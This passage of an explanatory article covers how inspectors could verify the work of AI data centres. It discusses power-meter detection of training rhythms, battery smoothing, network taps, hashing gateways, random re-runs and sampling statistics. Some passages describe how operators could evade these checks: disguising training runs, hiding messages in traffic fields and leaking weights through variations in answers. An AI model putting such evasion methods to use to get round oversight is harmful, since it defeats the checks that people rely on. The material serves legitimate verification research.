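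Outsiders can measure the size of a site well. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 could support about 850 MW of computers based on its visible cooling equipment, and about 900 MW based on its power equipment. An electricity company can measure consumption directly, but only of the power it supplies. Colossus 2 gets part of its power from its own gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, and a meter on the grid connection would not record that part.

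### What survives at the level of a rack or a building

A building's power meter measures the total power of all the machines inside. How clearly a pattern shows in that total depends on whether the machines change together. If 10,000 GPUs each drop by 300 W at the same moment, the total drops by 3 MW. If each rises and falls by 300 W at random times, the changes mostly cancel, and the total varies by only about 300 W × √10,000 = 30 kW. The GPUs in a large training run change power together, but the differences that depend on data vary from chip to chip. The meter therefore shows the rhythm of a large training run but almost nothing that could reveal the model's weights.

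Measurements on real machines show the power swings adding up this way. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* read the power of H100 GPUs and their host processors every 0.1 seconds while they fine-tuned a language model on 2 to 16 nodes. Both the average power and its standard deviation rose in proportion to the number of nodes. When 16 nodes trained an image generator, power swung between about 12 and 48 kW, mostly when training paused to test the model. These readings came from the chips' own sensors, which have gaps on the H100, so they may miss some short swings.

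*LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) is an open collection of similar recordings for fine-tuning and inference, with each power trace linked to the model, settings and hardware that produced it. According to the paper, researchers have had little open data of this kind.

The laboratory then used its recordings to simulate two data centres for a year, in steps of one minute. The first, with a design power of 10 MW, ran a mixture of training and fine-tuning jobs. Even when every node was busy, it never drew more than 7.3 MW, because real jobs rarely push the chips to their limit. Anyone who assumed that a fully busy site draws its design power would wrongly conclude that about a quarter of the machines were idle. The second, a 1 MW site, answered users' prompts. Its consumption followed the working day, rising after 9 am and falling after 10 pm. At both sites, the daily pattern became weaker as the machines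 became busier.

Power draw is also a poor measure of how much inference a busy server is doing. In the laboratory's tests of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, one node reached about 2.8 kW at 25 prompts a second, and its power barely changed between 100 and 1,000 prompts a second.

One-minute averages also remove the rhythm of training, which repeats about once a second. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, describes training at hourly resolution as similar to a large, steady industrial load, because most of its variation happens within a second or less. Inference follows users' daily and weekly habits, but a flat hourly load does not necessarily mean training. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) reconstructed the hourly consumption of a fleet of 155,410 GPUs over 185 days from records of their use. The fleet consumed about 56 MW, with a daily swing of only 6%, although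 part of it served users. Servers consume a good deal of power even while waiting for requests, so their total consumption changes much less than the number of requests does.

A faster meter can recover the rhythm of a job's power use, at least in simulation. Kimpson and colleagues modelled a site where one large training or inference job accounted for 90% of the peak computing power, with eight smaller jobs in the background. Each simulated recording lasted five minutes.

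A slow GPU or a congested network can change the time per training step, so looking for a peak at one fixed frequency works poorly. The researchers instead divided each recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and calculated the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz in each piece. A program then searched for the strongest path through the pieces, with a penalty for every jump in frequency. This method detected at least 96% of the training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The fixed-frequency test detected 98% when the rhythm was steady, but only 59% when it drifted by a typical 0.1 Hz.

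This needs only a modest meter, with at least two readings a second. (If the meter filters out fast changes before sampling, it needs about 3.4.) More readings do not help if each one averages over too long a period. Averaging over a window of τ seconds multiplies a swing of frequency f by

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

If a rhythm has one step a second, 64% of its swing remains when readings are averaged over a half-second window. A one-second window removes the swing entirely, because each reading covers exactly one high phase and one low phase. In the simulation, the detection rate was 94% with a half-second window and 32% with a one-second window.

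A detection shows that something in the building repeats about once a second, but not which machines are involved. The cause may be harmless, such as inference on large batches of documents or the GPUs' own power management, which produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz on an A100. The inference half of the simulation relies on assumptions that nobody has checked against a real site, and the researchers have not yet tested the method on measured power from many GPUs.

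### Hardware that smooths the power

Power swings of many megawatts can disturb the electricity grid, so operators have a reason to smooth them even if they have nothing to hide. A battery or capacitor charges when the GPUs need less power and discharges when they need more. The grid then supplies close to the average power, so a meter on the grid side records a nearly flat line.

*Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска* (2026), a Russian news report, counts 558 Tesla Megapack batteries in the first phase of Colossus 2, with a total capacity of 2.3 GWh, and lists load smoothing and backup power as the purposes of such batteries. If a 1 GW site's power dropped by 30% for 0.3 seconds in every training step, the missing energy in each step would be 90 million joules, or 25 kWh, and the batteries hold about 92,000 times that. Smoothing these drops is difficult because the batteries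 would have to switch between charging and discharging hundreds of megawatts about once a second for months, which takes expensive electronics, wears out the batteries and wastes some energy in every cycle. The news report does not give the speed at which the Colossus 2 batteries respond, so they may remove only slower changes. NVIDIA also builds energy storage into the power supplies of its GB300 racks, the type that makes up most of Colossus 2.

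Training can still be detectable when its power swings are partly smoothed. When Kimpson and colleagues removed half of the power swing at frequencies near the training rhythm, the detection rate fell by at most two percentage points. When they removed 90% to 100% of the swing at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, the rate fell to between 45% and 63%. They did not simulate storage that flattens the load completely, which would leave a grid-side meter with nothing to detect.

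The rhythm of training is still present in the current between the batteries and the computers, so an inspector could put a meter there. She could also measure the current into and out of the batteries, which must charge and discharge in that rhythm to cancel it. Both are possible if the batteries are outside the building or at the end of a row. If the storage is inside each rack's power supplies, the meters have to go inside the racks too, and Colossus 2 would need about 8,000 of them.

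## Could inspectors use physical measurement to check an AI data centre?

An inspector would have to find out what a site's chips are doing in a building that the operator controls, without learning the operator's model weights, code or customer data. The hardest version of this task is one in which rival states check each other. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide it into four questions:

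- Did the declared work run as described?
- Does that work meet the rules, for example by using a model that has passed a required safety test?
- Did the declared data centres do anything else?
- Does the operator have data centres that it has not declared?

Physical measurement helps mainly with the first and third questions. Inspectors would look for undeclared sites with satellite images, suppliers' records and intelligence work.

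The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains why inspectors would focus on computing hardware. Large clusters are hard to hide, governments can restrict access to physical chips in a way they can't with data or algorithms, and computation can be counted.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. Their proposal covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for months at a time, so it would not apply to small users.

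| Layer | What it provides | What it depends on | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own record of its work | The chip maker and its suppliers | Some features are already common |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Taps that both sides have vetted | Parts exist, but not the full system |
| Analogue sensors | Power and other physical signals | Sealed sensors, and trusted computers to re-run some of the work | Small-scale tests |
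| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Someone who knows and is willing to report | Has precedents, little preparation |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Staff being unable to lie undetected | Has precedents, little preparation |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | The inspecting state's own agencies | In use, but hard for others to check |

The first layer would reveal the most about a chip's work, but the inspector has to trust the chip, and attacks such as TEE.fail have already produced false attestations. The network taps and analogue sensors are separate devices that an inspector could add to existing sites. Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own. However, the two off-chip layers are less independent than they appear in the table because both need small, guarded clusters to analyse the evidence.

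### Why tap links instead of probing chips?

A network tap copies the traffic on a link without interrupting it. Because it captures the actual bits, the inspector does not need a leakage model or the chip's design. It can also be installed where the cables enter the building, whereas a near-field probe has to fit under the cold plate on every chip.

The traffic at this point is light. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates it for a unit of 256 GPUs serving a language model. The unit produces about 385,000 tokens a second, and each token leaves in a message of about 250 bytes, most of it formatting, so the unit sends 96 MB a second. A site with 200,000 GPUs would send about 75 GB a second, enough to fill about 220 hard disks of 30 TB in a day. The GPU links inside a single Blackwell rack could carry enough data in an hour to fill about 70 times as many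 disks.

Cankaya estimates that the parts for the taps would cost $885,000, allowing for 100 times as much traffic. This is about 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 site, though the estimate leaves out development, installation and guarding. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. The German exchange records and timestamps its trading traffic with 60 such devices.

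Taps inside the building would reveal more but cost more. Cankaya estimates that tapping the links to storage would cost 0.3% to 0.5% of the site's cost, and tapping the optical links between groups of GPUs would cost 0.2% to 1.5%. Taps on those optical links could record only random samples. Within a rack, GPUs usually communicate over copper, which needs active electronics to tap. Chip vendors would have to help, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start. This gap in coverage is growing as racks hold more GPUs.

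### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes a design for a gateway that carries all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The operator keeps the data, and the inspector receives only hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from it. Changing one bit of the data changes its hash completely, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. If the inspector later asks for a particular piece of data, its hash shows whether the operator has handed over the original.

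The inspector supplies the computer that calculates the hashes, so the operator needs to be sure that it sends out nothing else. The hashes leave through an optical splitter, two glass fibres fused so that the light divides between them. This gives the operator a copy of everything sent, and he recalculates each hash. He also re-sends the hashes on his own schedule, which prevents the inspector's computer from signalling through their timing. The inspector uses a second splitter, on the operator's output, to check that the operator has not altered the hashes. The splitters have no electronics, and both sides can examine them under a microscope.

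The gateway also removes places where an operator could hide messages in outgoing traffic. For example, some packet fields may hold any number, so the gateway overwrites them with random values. Neither side should control these values, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two with XOR. The result is random as long as at least one side chose randomly.

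This design does not require any chip that both sides trust. That matters because, according to Cankaya, three decades of nuclear arms-control research produced no electronics that both sides trusted, apart from extremely simple chips.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They have so far built only a software simulation, which handled about 39 million bits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built a device that cleans traffic at that speed, but they assume that one party can be trusted to run it.

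The gateway checks what leaves the site, so it does not directly detect hidden work whose results stay inside. Some information could also get past it in small variations between a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, 200,000 GPUs generating text at full capacity could leak 40 million bits a second this way, enough to move a 1 TB model in under three days. To prevent this, the inspector must be able to reproduce the answers exactly.

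### Re-running a random sample

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a proposal for using the hashes. In it, Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes the following procedure:

1. Taps hash the traffic in fixed slices. Both sides store the hashes, while the operator keeps the traffic and a list of what each slice contains.
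2. Later, the inspector chooses hashes at random and sends her requests in over a one-way link.
3. The operator copies the matching data, and whatever is needed to repeat the computation, into a sealed room inside the data centre.
4. Computers supplied by the operator, the inspector and a third party check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and compare the results.
5. They check the work against the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
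6. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides see it.

Repeating a large model's computation takes powerful GPUs, which both sides may distrust. Cankaya proposes having a small trusted chip supervise an ordinary GPU. The trusted chip gives the GPU the inputs but not the operator's reported answer, so the GPU can match that answer only by doing the calculation.

The repeated result also has to match exactly. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The operator therefore has to record the chip model, the weights, the software, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests ran together. During inference, only the number of requests running together changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has reproduced a GPU's rounding in software for a model with 4 billion weights, but the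 program is not yet efficient.

The inspector also needs to know that no data is leaving the building by a route the taps miss. Cankaya proposes guards, cameras and sensors that detect suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. These sensors would send the inspector only an alarm.

Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has built it. Splitters and high-speed taps are commercial products, and the method for repeating inference works on a small scale. The sealed room and the traffic cleaner built into fixed hardware do not exist yet. Cankaya was also the lead or sole author of the Oxford paper and the cost estimates for taps, so the three documents are not independent sources.

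### How many checks are enough?

Suppose an operator has altered 1% of its devices and an inspection always reveals an alteration. Each randomly chosen device has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that n checks find at least one altered device is

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, the same odds as in the search for altered chips in a batch. The calculation also applies to pieces of recorded work:

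| Random checks | Chance of catching a 1% violation | Chance of catching a 0.1% violation | Largest violation consistent with a clean result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 0.03% |

*If You Can't Trust, Then Verify*, a plain-language account of the MIRI design, gives a shortcut for the last column. If n random checks find nothing, the share in violation is probably smaller than 3/n. The size of the site hardly matters, so 300 clean checks give about the same limit for 10,000 GPUs as for 500,000.

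But in a cluster of 100,000 H200s, 1% is 1,000 GPUs, which at peak speed could do 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, in just under four months. Reducing the possible violation to about 30 GPUs would take 10,000 checks. Inspectors could do that many checks much more easily by re-running requests than by opening hardware.

If an inspection finds only half of the alterations, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching a 1% violation, compared with 95% for perfect checks. Inspectors can also sample only the traffic they have a record of, so no number of checks will find work that never crossed a tap.

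Cankaya's alternative to the sealed room is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. One GPU took 803 seconds to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights, but an inspector needs proofs for only a sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to limit violations to 0.028% of requests. The proofs do not yet reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly.

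### What power meters add

Taps and re-runs can confirm that the declared work happened, but they don't show whether the chips also did other work. Baker and colleagues would use power meters to check for that. The inspector would estimate how much energy the declared work should take and compare that with the energy the chips used.

On its own this comparison is weak, since a meter could miss hidden work of up to 1.16 times a chip's capacity. Kimpson and colleagues derive that limit from a simple formula:

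hidden operations = (uncertainty in the declared work's energy + uncertainty in the idle power) / least energy per hidden operation

An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the declared work uses 42% of that capacity, at 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule per operation, it could draw anywhere from 144 to 287 W, a range of 143 W. Idle power is uncertain by another 41 W, which brings the total uncertainty to 184 W. Hidden operations can use as little as 0.51 trillionths of a joule each, so that uncertainty could hide about 360 trillion of them a second. This is more than the chip's 16-bit capacity, which is possible because simpler number formats run faster.

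By re-running the declared work, the inspector can measure how much energy it takes, which shrinks the first uncertainty and so lowers the limit. The re-runs also check that the declared work really ran, which the power calculation depends on. The meter, in turn, would detect extra work that left no trace in the traffic.

Hiding training from a meter on a whole building could also require more computing. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising a large training run. The most effective one hid the run in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, training with this disguise took 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model.

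### Seeing enough without seeing too much

How much an inspector has to see depends on the rule. A power meter might be enough to check a limit on large training runs. It would be of little use for a rule that forbids particular uses of an approved model, because checking that means reading some of the prompts and answers. Cankaya wants the system to check such rules, so he would record the content of the traffic instead of totals.

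Cankaya's design keeps that content inside the building, but the operator then has the most to lose in the sealed room, where the inspector's computer handles model weights and customer data. He warns that even a leak of a few bits could matter. A device could leak one bit by failing on purpose, so the two sides would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate. However, the room might need only three racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

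Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar conflict. They want to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead, but measuring its radiation would reveal how it is built. Researchers developed systems that analyse the measurements in isolation and show the inspector only a pass or a fail.

Probes on chips create the same conflict. Close-range recordings have already revealed the weights of small networks, so an operator would have good reason to refuse an inspector's close-range probe. Slower recordings of electric current reveal less, and the hashing method could protect them too, since the raw recording would stay on site and the inspector would hold only its hash.

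Baker and colleagues also warn that inspection could slow innovation and concentrate information and power. They suggest limiting it to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The impact statement of *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds the risks that someone could use the tools for harm and that research on inspection could help people evade it.

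### Cost, false accusations and readiness

Re-running work exactly might cost far more than the taps. In the discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that a single unpredictable software component would break an exact match. Operators might have to freeze or rebuild much of their software, which the reader expected to slow most work and push it onto unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that most inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek has made its latest model's inference fully repeatable. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training.

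Training is harder to check because each step depends on all the earlier ones. *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify* says that checking one result would normally mean restarting from the last saved copy of the model and using the whole data centre to repeat the work since then. It suggests using newer training methods in which separate groups of computers work alone for long periods, so that an inspector could re-run one group's share. This idea is speculative. Cankaya would start with inference and, for now, examine models after training is finished.

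The objection about false accusations is harder to answer. Cankaya argues for random checks on the grounds that a state that wants to cheat secretly cannot risk being caught even once. This works only if a failed check is good evidence of cheating. If technical faults cause one in 1,000 checks of an honest operator to fail, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. They would have the same chance of catching an operator who cheated on 0.1% of its work. Several readers of the draft made a similar point about its use of AI systems to judge whether a model's answers break the rules. Those systems will make mistakes, and inspectors who see many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

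Cankaya agrees that this is a serious problem. He proposes testing the system to find its usual faults, then agreeing on steps in which the operator discloses more and more until both sides know what caused an alarm, but he leaves the details open. Kimpson suggests treating an alarm as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly, as a reason to investigate and not as proof of a violation. False alarms should be less of a problem for yes-or-no checks, such as whether data matches its hash or a model is on the approved list, than for judgements about how someone used a model.

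Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, while whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. One reader of the MIRI draft wanted inspectors to begin with the telemetry that cloud companies already collect. The readings would not have to be conclusive, because one that looked like training would only prompt an inspection. This approach would work better with a cooperative company than with a hostile state, which could falsify the readings.

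Another reader noted that none of this would catch a data centre the inspector didn't know about, so the parties would also have to track chips. Cankaya considers chip tracking very important but mostly a political problem, and leaves it out of his design. The nuclear inspection system took decades to build and still has gaps, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and AI is developing too fast to allow that much time. For a first hardware demonstration, Cankaya and colleagues propose one AI server, one gateway and one server to check the results.
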